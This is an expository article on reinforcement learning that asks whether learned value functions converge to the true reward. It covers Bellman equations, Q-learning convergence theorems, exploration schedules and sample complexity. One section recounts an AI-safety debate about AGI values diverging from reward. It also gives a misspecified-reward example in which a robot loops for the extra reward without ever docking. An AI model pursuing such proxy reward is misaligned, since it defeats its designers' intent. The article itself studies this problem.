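# Whether a learned value function converges to the true reward in large action spaces and changing environments

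## What it means for learned values to match the true reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and chess and, more recently, to improve language models' answers to mathematical problems. Many of its algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from a situation or an action, and these estimates are called values. According to classical theorems, the estimates become exact under certain conditions. However, "the true reward" can refer to several different quantities, and an agent can estimate one of them correctly while getting another wrong.

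### Reward, return and policy

A robot vacuum cleaner has to find its charging dock. It moves along a corridor with three positions, A, B and C, and the dock is just past C. At each step the robot rolls forward or back, but a wall behind A keeps it at A if it rolls back from there. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. The robot is the agent, the corridor and dock are its environment, and its position is the state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick a direction in each state. A policy can involve chance, such as flipping a coin at every step.

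This corridor is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. What happens when the robot rolls forward from B doesn't depend on how it got there. If a low battery could stop it halfway, the state would also have to include the battery level.

Reward belongs to a single step. The return adds up the rewards from now on and counts later ones for less:

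$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that docks on its next move has a return of 1. If it needs two moves, the return is 0.9, and if it needs three, 0.81. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, says that discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and favours reaching the goal sooner. In his example, a small grid much like the corridor, setting $\gamma = 0$ means that only an action that enters the goal immediately has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, which is permissible when the task has a limited length, every action has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal later, so the agent can't use the values to choose a direction.

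### True values and the Bellman equations

The true value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The value of an action, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Neither definition looks easy to compute, since each averages over every possible future. The Bellman equation makes the problem manageable by relating each state's value to the values of the states one step on:

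$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, the coin-flipping policy has true values of 0.429 at A, 0.524 at B and 0.736 at C. The value at B is 0.9 times the average of the other two, as the equation requires.

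The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the expected return under the best policy there is. Its Bellman equation has a maximum where the other has an average over the policy's actions:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The optimal value of a state is what the agent gets by taking the best action and acting as well as possible from then on. The robot does best by rolling forward every time, which gives optimal values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Murphy notes that only the optimal value function satisfies this equation, so any solution an algorithm finds must be that function.

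So B has a true value of 0.524 and also a true value of 0.9. Both figures are correct, for different policies.

### Learning from prediction errors

Solving either equation directly requires the transition probabilities $p$ and the expected rewards $R$, which an agent usually lacks. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does without them. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ for each state and, after every step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, corrects it:

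$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the prediction error, or TD error. Before the step, the agent's estimate was $V(s)$. After the step, the agent has received one actual reward and has a new estimate of the rest, so $r + \gamma V(s')$ is a slightly better informed estimate of the same quantity. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

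Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and $\eta = 0.5$. The first time the robot rolls from C into the dock, the error is 1 and the estimate for C rises to 0.5. The estimate for B stays at 0 until the robot next rolls from B to C. That step brings no reward, but C now has an estimate of 0.5, so the error is 0.45 and the estimate for B rises to 0.225. Positive estimates spread backwards along the corridor in this way, one step per visit.

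When the value estimates are correct, the errors average to zero even if individual errors are not zero. For example, a coin-flipping robot with the correct value of 0.736 at C still has an error of about +0.264 when it docks and about −0.264 when it rolls back. One weakness of the rule is that its target is partly an estimate, so an error at one state can spread to its neighbours.

Q-learning applies the same idea to actions and assumes that the best-looking action will follow:

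$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

If the conditions of the convergence proofs hold, the maximum makes these estimates converge to the optimal values even when the agent does not act optimally.

### Four things the estimates could converge to

In many systems the learned value function is a critic, a separate part that forecasts the return while another part chooses the actions. The critic estimates the value of the current policy. In language model training, for example, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete. Training adjusts the critic to minimise the average of $(V(s) - G)^2$, where $G$ is the return. This average is smallest when $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s]$, the mean return of whichever policy produced the data. As *TPPO*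 (2026) points out, the critic's target therefore changes every time training changes the policy. The rule that gives out the reward can stay fixed during this process. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts a reward model, which trainers hold fixed as a stand-in for the quality of an answer, with a critic, which has to track a changing policy.

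A strong mathematician is more likely than a weak one to complete a half-finished proof. Similarly, a partial solution's chance of success depends on the model that will finish it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, a strong language model from OpenAI, estimated this chance poorly when it had too little information about that model.

The optimal value depends only on the rewards, the discount factor and how the environment works, not on what the agent currently does. People usually mean this value when they talk about an agent discovering what is really worth doing. It is much harder to learn than the value of the agent's current behavior, because it covers courses of action the agent may never have tried.

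Predicting the reward at each step is different from predicting value. At B the correct reward prediction is 0 in both directions, although B is a good place to be. TD learning with $\gamma = 0$ reduces to this kind of prediction. An agent that plans ahead can also learn a reward prediction separately, since it needs to forecast the rewards along an imagined course of action.

Such an agent can add those forecasts up, and the summed reward of an imagined plan is the last thing "the true reward" might mean. For a plan of $n$ steps the full sum is

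$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \;+\; \gamma^n\, V(s_{t+n})$$

The final term accounts for what happens after the plan ends, and without it a comparison of plans can be useless. From B, the plans "roll forward once" and "roll back once" both collect a reward of 0, so only the value of the state where each plan ends distinguishes them.

### The slide

Confusion between these quantities surfaced in 2021, when the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published *My AGI Threat Model*. He described an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, that would plan with a learned model of the world and judge its plans with a learned value function. In the post's original wording, he warned that this value function might differ from the reward function, and was bound to, because the two take different inputs. A reward function might check only whether someone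 is pressing a button, while the value function would apply to any concept in the agent's model of the world, including ones that no reward function could evaluate.

Abram Demski, also an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody should want value and reward to be equal. For example, if an agent's reward is its height above the ground, then near the top of a slide, on its way down, its reward is high but its value is low because it will soon be at the bottom.

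Suppose the reward at each time step is the agent's height in metres, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that has just started down a slide collects 2, then 1, then 0 forever, so the value of its position is $2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$. An agent that stays on a step one metre high collects 1 forever, which is worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. The slide has twice the immediate reward but less than a third of the value. A value function that returned 2 for the slide and 1 for the step would match the reward function exactly but rank the two positions in the wrong order.

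Demski proposed calling a value function correct when it solves the Bellman equation for a given reward function and a given model of the world. Byrnes answered that he had been thinking of an agent that imagines a long plan and scores it as a whole, and that this score should approach what the reward function would give. Demski accepted this setup but objected that the two would not be equal, because a reward function gives one number per step, while a value is a single number that covers the whole plan and the rewards after it ends. Byrnes agreed and changed the wording in the post to "(sum of the) reward function".

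Demski was right about the definition, but the point about inputs still holds, because an agent has to express its values in whatever concepts it has learned. His definition also leaves a gap for agents that plan, because a value function can solve the Bellman equation for the agent's model of the world and still be wrong about the world if the model is wrong.

Designers can make the opposite mistake and write values into the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a simple case in which a reward function that mixes a little of the means with the ends leads to severe misalignment. In the corridor, for example, C is valuable because it is next to the dock, so a designer might add a reward of 0.25 for entering C. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot at C would then get a return of about 1.18 by shuttling between B and C for ever and never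 charging, compared with 1 for docking.

### Accurate estimates and good behaviour

The coin-flipping robot's values of 0.429, 0.524 and 0.736 are far too low as estimates of the optimal values, by almost half at A. Yet a robot that always moves towards the option with the highest of these values rolls forward every time, which is the optimal policy, because choosing the best action requires only that the estimates put the options in the right order.

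Deep reinforcement learning, which stores values in neural networks, has relied on this tolerance for years. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained agents to control simulated bodies and compared their value networks with the returns the agents obtained. On a two-legged walking task, the networks fitted their training targets well but differed from the true value function by about 50 percent, yet the agents kept improving. The inaccurate estimates still helped, since agents trained without a value baseline ended up with almost ten times less reward.

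The same pattern holds for language models. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) examined the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, on mathematical problems. The critic's estimates of the chance of success from a partial solution were often wrong, and even at ranking alternative next steps it barely beat random guessing. Training still worked, presumably because the final reward also enters the updates. Shan and colleagues fitted critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to the values of one frozen model, ten times at each size, and found that the larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones. Many developers have dropped the critic and instead compare each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same question.

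Accurate value estimates can still help training. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average result of several new continuations from each partial solution, training reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

An agent can also have accurate values and still behave badly. The plainest case is a robot that knows the coin-flipping values exactly and goes on flipping coins. An appendix to *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) describes a less obvious case, with two states and a value function that has a single adjustable number, $w$. Acting on the estimates is optimal whenever state 2 has the higher estimate, which any negative $w$ achieves. The learner observes the optimal policy and fits its estimates to the returns by a form of TD learning. It converges to the closest fit available, in squared error weighted by how often each state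 occurs, and that fit gives state 1 the higher estimate. An agent that acts on these estimates does worse than the policy the learner observed, because squared error doesn't account for where the better action changes.

If an AGI's learned values differed from its reward, the difference would affect what it tries to bring about. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes wrote that an AGI's value function would converge to summed reward "Maybe sometimes", mainly with simple reward functions, "but not reliably". A year later, Alex Turner went further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so no capable agent will explore that way, and the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little" to real agents.

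## When convergence is proved

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* illustrates the convergence theorems with value iteration, an algorithm in which a large reward raises the value estimates of neighboring states, then of their neighbors, until all the estimates settle. Value iteration computes these estimates from known transition probabilities and expected rewards, without trying any actions, so its convergence proof has no condition about exploration. Exploration becomes a condition when an agent has to learn from experience, as in Q-learning, whose convergence proof builds on the one for value iteration.

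### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from arbitrary estimates, such as 0 for every state, and uses the Bellman equation for optimal values as an update rule:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

One update of every state makes a sweep. Take an environment with two states, A and B, unrelated to the corridor positions of the same names. In A the agent can stay, for a reward of 1, or go to B, for a reward of 0. In B it receives 2 at every step for ever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, B is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. Going from A to B is therefore worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. An agent that stays once and then goes gets $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$, so it should go at once. Starting from zero, value iteration gives these estimates:

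| Sweep | "Stay" in A | "Go" in A | Value of A | Value of B | Largest error in a state's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| Limit | 17.2 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 0 |

After $k$ sweeps, the estimates equal the best return an agent could collect in $k$ steps. Over two steps, staying twice brings 1.9 and going brings 1.8, so "stay" has the higher estimate. Over three steps, the agent can collect the reward of 2 twice, so "go" has the higher estimate from the third sweep on. After the third sweep, the estimates are still less than a third of the true values, but an agent that acted on them would already behave optimally.

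The largest error falls by a tenth with each sweep. In general, a sweep multiplies it by $\gamma$ or less, and the proof is short. The optimal values solve the Bellman equation, so a sweep leaves them unchanged. Now compare a sweep that starts from $V_k$ with one that starts from $V^*$. For any one action, the two bracketed terms contain the same reward, which cancels. What remains is $\gamma$ times the average difference between $V_k$ and $V^*$ over the possible next states, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't widen the gap, because two maxima differ by no more than the largest difference between matching terms. If $E_k$ is the largest error in any state's value after $k$ sweeps, it follows that

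$$E_{k+1} \;\le\; \gamma\,E_k$$

Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction. The Bellman equation therefore has only one solution: if there were two, a sweep would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. We can also calculate how many sweeps are needed for a given accuracy. In the example, 51 sweeps bring every estimate to within 0.1 of its true value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, B is worth 200 and the same accuracy takes 757 sweeps.

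### The Q-learning theorem

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't compute the average over next states, but it can take an action and see which state follows. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, describe Q-learning as value iteration with such samples in place of the averages. They also explain why it helps to store values of actions rather than of states. To update a state's value, an agent needs the average outcome of every action before it can take the maximum, and one sample shows the outcome of only one action. An agent that stores action values can take the maximum over its current estimates for the next state, so a single transition gives it a target that is correct on average, given those estimates.

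Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved in detail that it converges. Jaakkola and colleagues and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, then derived the result from stochastic approximation, the general theory of finding a quantity from noisy measurements. For readers without that background, *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) sets out a nearly self-contained proof. According to the theorem, the estimate $Q(s,a)$ converges to the optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ for every state and action, with probability 1, under these conditions:

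1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for each pair of a state and an action.
2. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and they never change.
3. The rewards are bounded, meaning that none is larger in size than some fixed number.
4. The discount factor is below 1.
5. The agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often.
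6. For each pair, the learning rates $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$ of successive updates lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

Some of these conditions can be weakened. Tsitsiklis assumed only finite variance for the rewards. The discount factor can be 1 if every way of acting eventually reaches a final state, as in a game that always ends.

Watkins and Dayan called infinite trials of every state-action pair the "most important condition". They acknowledged that it was a strong condition, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less when outcomes involve chance. Any finite number of trials could miss a rare outcome. The trials don't have to be consecutive, and the agent doesn't have to carry them out itself. Murphy notes that Q-learning can use logs from an existing system that involved no reinforcement learning. Such logs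 would spare the agent its dangerous experiments, provided they already recorded many repetitions of them.

Tsitsiklis found that Watkins and Dayan's original result relied on an implicit assumption that the schedule of updates didn't depend on chance. That assumption excludes agents that choose what to try next based on what they have learned so far. His proof covers such agents, which are the ones of interest here.

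### Why the estimates converge

Suppose that from some time on every entry in the table is within a distance $D$ of its correct value. By the contraction argument, the average target for each entry is then within $\gamma D$ of the correct value. Each update mixes the old estimate with a new target:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\text{average target} + \text{noise})$$

If the old estimate's share of the mixture shrinks to zero and the noise averages out, every entry ends up within slightly more than $\gamma D$ of its correct value. The same argument can then be repeated from this smaller distance. In Tsitsiklis's proof, each repetition multiplies the bound on the distance by $\gamma(1+2\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ small enough to keep this factor below 1, so the distances shrink to zero.

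Most of the conditions have a clear role in the proof. A discount factor below 1 makes each bound on the estimates' distance from the optimal values smaller than the last. Because the table is finite, there is a time by which every entry is within the new bound. Each estimate has its own entry, so correcting one doesn't disturb another, as it can in a neural network with shared parameters. Because the dynamics never change, the optimal values stay the same throughout learning. Bounded rewards keep both the estimates and the noise bounded.

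The first of two conditions on the learning rates is that they are large enough to remove the effect of the initial estimate. After $n$ updates the initial estimate still has a share of $(1-\eta_1)(1-\eta_2)\cdots(1-\eta_n)$ in the current one, and with rates below 1 this share goes to zero only if the rates have an infinite sum. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 2 and ends the run. With learning rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, this share approaches 1/2, so an estimate that starts at 0 converges to 1 instead of 2, even if the agent tries the action infinitely many times.

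Requiring the squared learning rates to have a finite sum makes the noise average out. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and ends the run, so its true value is 0.5. With a constant learning rate of 0.5, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.29. A rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th update satisfies both requirements and makes the estimate the average of all its targets. A constant rate also works when nothing is random, as in the A and B example.

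### An action the agent never tries

Suppose a Q-learning agent in state A starts with an estimate of 0 for both actions and never tries "go". Each time it stays, it moves its estimate for "stay" towards 1 plus 0.9 times the higher of its two estimates. The estimate for "go" remains at 0, so the higher one is the estimate for "stay". That estimate settles at 10, the solution of $Q = 1 + 0.9\,Q$, although the correct value is 17.2.

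The agent can't detect the mistake from its experience, because once the estimate has reached 10, every prediction error is exactly zero. It also has no reason to change its behavior, since 10 is more than 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can reach this position on its own if it happens to stay on its first move.

The proof by Watkins and Dayan uses a card game to describe exactly what the agent has learned. The bottom card of the deck lists the initial estimates, and each trial adds a card on top that records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. A player in some state chooses an action, then discards cards from the top until one records that action in that state. The player then tosses a coin whose probability of landing heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state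 and plays on with the cards underneath. On tails, the player continues searching for a matching card. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate, and the game ends.

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's estimates are, at every step, exactly the optimal values of this game, in which each card records one of the agent's past trials. They then proved that the game converges to the real environment as the deck grows, provided that the deck keeps gaining cards for every action in every state. The agent that only stays has no card for "go", so the game's reward for going is the initial estimate of 0. The agent therefore learns values that are optimal for the game but wrong for the real environment. Watkins and Dayan also point out that an agent that replays the same cards forever converges to the optimal values for the sample of transitions it has seen, which may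 differ from the environment's.

A single trial of "go" might not correct the mistake. If the agent's estimate of B were already 20, one trial with a learning rate of 0.5 would raise "go" from 0 to 9, still below 10, and a second would raise it to 13.5. If its estimate of B were 0, the first trial would leave "go" at 0. B never leads back to A, so someone has to return the agent to A before it can try again.

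In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) observed that purely greedy learning doesn't generally converge to optimal solutions, because the agent doesn't explore enough. They noted that it had still produced the world's best backgammon program and good systems for controlling elevators and scheduling space shuttle work.

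### Prediction and control

The true value of A under the policy of always staying is also 10. TD learning of state values, which researchers call prediction, would correctly give 10. Finding the best policy, which is called control, also requires the value of "go".

Jaakkola and colleagues show that TD learning converges to the same predictions as a version of Q-learning with only one action available in each state. With one action per state, trying every action only requires visiting every state, so the agent needs no experience of actions its policy never takes. The critic in language model training solves a prediction problem of this kind.

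### Exploration that fades

The Q-learning theorem concerns only the estimates. An agent that picked its actions at random for ever would satisfy it, and would end up with perfect values and terrible behavior. Singh and colleagues asked how an agent could come to act well while it learns. They studied SARSA, an algorithm that differs from Q-learning in one term:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

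Here $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning would use the action with the highest estimate. SARSA is an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the agent's own behavior, including its exploratory actions. If the agent always chooses between "stay" and "go" with equal probability in A, SARSA's estimate for "stay" converges to about 16.5 instead of 17.2, because the agent will sometimes stay in A again afterwards.

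Experimenting can even change which action is best. Singh and colleagues constructed a small environment with three states and two actions, left and right. For an agent that doesn't experiment, going right from one of the states has a value of 75.8 and going left 74.9. But going right leads to a place where a wrong move loses a lot of reward, so an agent that makes half its moves at random does better going left, by 58.8 to 58.6. For a robot that has to keep experimenting near a staircase, the second pair of values may be more useful.

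For SARSA to reach the optimal values, the agent must gradually stop exploring, but not too soon. It must take every action infinitely often in each state it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it must choose the action with the highest estimate with probability 1. Singh and colleagues called such a policy GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", and proved that it makes both SARSA's estimates and the agent's behavior optimal. Their proof also requires the other conditions of the Q-learning theorem and assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, since it has to revisit states without being reset.

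One schedule that works is to choose a random action with probability $c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state, where $c$ is between 0 and 1, and the best-looking action otherwise. The probability falls to zero, but the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, so by an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent makes infinitely many random choices. With $c/n^2$, the sum is finite and exploration ends too early. Under this schedule, with two actions and $c = 0.9$, an action that looks worse from the start has a 41 percent chance of never being chosen.

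Even the schedule that satisfies the theorem explores very little. With $c/n$ and the same numbers, an agent that visits a state a million times will try the worse-looking action there between six and seven times on average, which leaves very little evidence for correcting an estimate that started too low.

The alternative is to keep exploring at a constant rate. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA also converges for a common family of policies that do this, in which an action's probability depends on its rank. It converges to the values of the best policy that explores that much. Singh and colleagues called this approach "somewhat self-contradictory" because the learning rates still have to fall to zero, so the agent keeps exploring but eventually can't learn from what it finds.

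### How long the limit takes

The theorem does not bound how long the errors take to become small. Tsitsiklis left open how fast Q-learning converges and remarked that it uses information inefficiently, since it uses each observation only once. In experiments at the time, methods that estimated the transition probabilities were much faster.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, found that two learning rates can both satisfy the convergence theorem and still lead to very different convergence times. They expressed the time Q-learning needs in terms of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent (10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$). If the learning rate at the $n$th update is $1/n^\omega$, with $\omega$ between 1/2 and 1, the time grows polynomially in this number. If the rate is $1/n$, the time grows exponentially,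 and they proved with a simple example that no better analysis could remove the exponential.

State B shows the effect, although nothing about it is random. The agent receives 2, returns to B and updates its estimate, which starts at 0. At the $n$th update a rate of $1/n$ multiplies the error by $1 - (1-\gamma)/n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the estimate is 10.6 after a thousand updates and 15.3 after a million, while the true value is 20. To come within 0.1 of the true value, the agent needs approximately this many updates:

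| Learning rate at the $n$th update | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 51 | 757 |
| $1/n^{0.6}$ | 2,200 | 1.6 million |
| $1/n$ | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | $10^{330}$ |

With a rate of $1/n$, the estimate is the average of all the targets so far. This removes noise well when the targets are correct on average from the start. In Q-learning, the early targets contain the agent's early estimates, which are wrong, and the average gives those targets as much weight as recent ones. With the constant rate of 1, each new target replaces the old estimate, but this works only because B has no noise.

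Choosing a learning rate remains difficult in practice. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* reports that constant rates leave a persistent bias and that polynomially decaying rates make convergence prohibitively slow. The paper studies a rate that decreases linearly to zero over a number of updates fixed in advance. The classical theorem does not cover this schedule because the rates have a finite sum, and the agent stops learning when the rate reaches zero.

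The speed of convergence also depends on how evenly the agent samples its actions. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvári (1997) found that if the agent tries each state-action pair with a fixed frequency and $R(1-\gamma)$ is below 1/2, the error shrinks on the order of $1/t^{R(1-\gamma)}$, where $t$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal frequencies, the exponent is 0.1, and halving this bound on the error takes about a thousand times as many steps. If the agent tries the rarest pair a tenth as often as the most common, the exponent is 0.01 and the factor is about $10^{30}$. Under a GLIE policy, the frequency of inferior actions falls to zero, so $R$ does too and the result gives no rate.

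## Large action spaces

Q-learning could need an astronomical number of updates even in the earlier examples, which had at most two actions in each state. Many tasks have far more actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) gives recommender systems, industrial plants and language models as examples, and notes that the methods available at the time were difficult or impossible to apply to them. An agent with a separate table entry for each action must collect evidence about each one, so the data it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

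### How many samples a table needs

When a single state has $K$ actions, each of which pays 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise, the agent has to estimate each action's average reward separately, because trials of one action give no information about the others. After 25 trials of an action, its average reward has a standard error of at most 0.1, and halving that error takes four times as many trials. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the known result that any method needs at least on the order of $(K/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ trials to find an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\delta$.

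With many states, the agent also has to reach a state before it can try anything there. Theorists often set this difficulty aside by assuming a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent asks about. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied a simple way to use one. The agent requests the same number of samples for every state-action pair, takes the observed frequencies as transition probabilities and runs value iteration on the resulting model. With $S$ states, $A$ actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, a total of

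$$\frac{68\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{12\,SA}{\delta}$$

samples puts every estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal action value, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Intuitively, the cube comes from a limit on the variance of the whole return. Write $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that matter, and $n$ for the number of samples per pair. The return lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance can't exceed $H^2$. That variance is the sum of what the individual steps contribute, so each of the $H$ steps contributes about $H$ at most on average. The typical error per step is then about $\sqrt{H/n}$, the errors add up to about $H^{1.5}/\sqrt{n}$, and $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per pair are enough to push the total below $\varepsilon$. Assuming the greatest possible uncertainty at every step would instead give an error of about $H/\sqrt{n}$ per step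 and $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ in total, which would take $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples per pair.

For a million states, a thousand actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the count before constants and logarithms is

$$\frac{10^6 \times 10^3}{(0.01)^3 \times (0.1)^2} = 10^{17}$$

A simulator that produced a billion samples a second would need just over three years. With the constants that Azar and colleagues proved and a 5 percent chance of failure, the count rises to about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ samples, which would take about 5,600 years at the same rate. An error of 0.1 is strict in this example because values can be as large as 100. Accepting an error of 1 cuts the count by a factor of a hundred, but it remains proportional to the number of actions.

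No algorithm can avoid this growth in general. Azar and colleagues presented a lower bound of the same order for every learning method. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the 2013 version of that proof and give their own proof for methods that decide in advance how often to sample each state-action pair. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of samples these methods need to find a near-optimal policy agree up to a constant factor. For methods that choose each sample based on earlier ones, they cite a lower bound that is weaker only in its logarithmic term.

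Plain Q-learning needs even more samples. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that it needs on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples with a simulator, ignoring logarithmic factors, which comes to $10^{19}$ in the example. They used learning rates such as $1/(1+(1-\gamma)n)$ at the $n$th update, which avoid the exponential slowdown that Even-Dar and Mansour found with $1/n$. They also constructed an environment with only four states and two actions in which Q-learning can't avoid the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. When each state has a single action, Q-learning becomes TD learning and the extra factor disappears. They attributed the difference to the maximum in Q-learning's target, which makes the estimates too high.

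### The largest of many noisy estimates

Suppose $n$ actions all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each is off by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest one is not, because the agent picks it for being large. Call the largest estimate $M$. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \;\le\; n\,e^{t^2/2}$$

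The left inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The right one replaces the largest of the $n$ exponentials with their sum, and each of them averages $e^{t^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le (\ln n)/t + t/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the average excess is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Numerical integration gives the exact figures:

| Equally good actions | Average excess of the largest estimate | Upper bound $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ | Samples per action that bring the excess down to 0.1 |
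|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1,050 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 1,900 |

The last column assumes that one sample has a standard deviation of 1, so the average of $m$ samples has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$. This maximisation bias grows slowly with the number of actions and vanishes as the noise does, so it doesn't contradict the Q-learning theorem. But while the noise lasts, the bias builds up from state to state. Suppose every state has a thousand equally good actions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each maximum is 0.32 too high. The update passes nine tenths of that to the preceding state, where another maximum adds 0.32, and the total settles at $0.32/(1-0.9) = 3.2$.

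Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, uses two tables trained on separate experience. One table chooses the best-looking action and the other supplies its value:

$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow Q_1(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big) - Q_1(s,a)\,\big]$$

The tables swap roles at random between updates. An action that $Q_1$ overestimates by chance is not especially likely to be overestimated by $Q_2$, so the bias is zero when all actions are equally good.

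When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning tends to underestimate the maximum. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1 and the noise again has a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20, while the double estimate averages 0.76 because $Q_1$ picks the worse action 24 percent of the time. With one action worth 1 and 999 worth 0, the ordinary maximum averages about 3.2, while the double estimate averages about 0.02 because $Q_1$ picks the good action less than 2 percent of the time. Neither is close to the true value of 1, and only more data per action will help. Each table also receives only half of the experience. Li and colleagues noted that nobody had shown whether double Q-learning needs fewer samples than the plain version.

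### Sequences of actions

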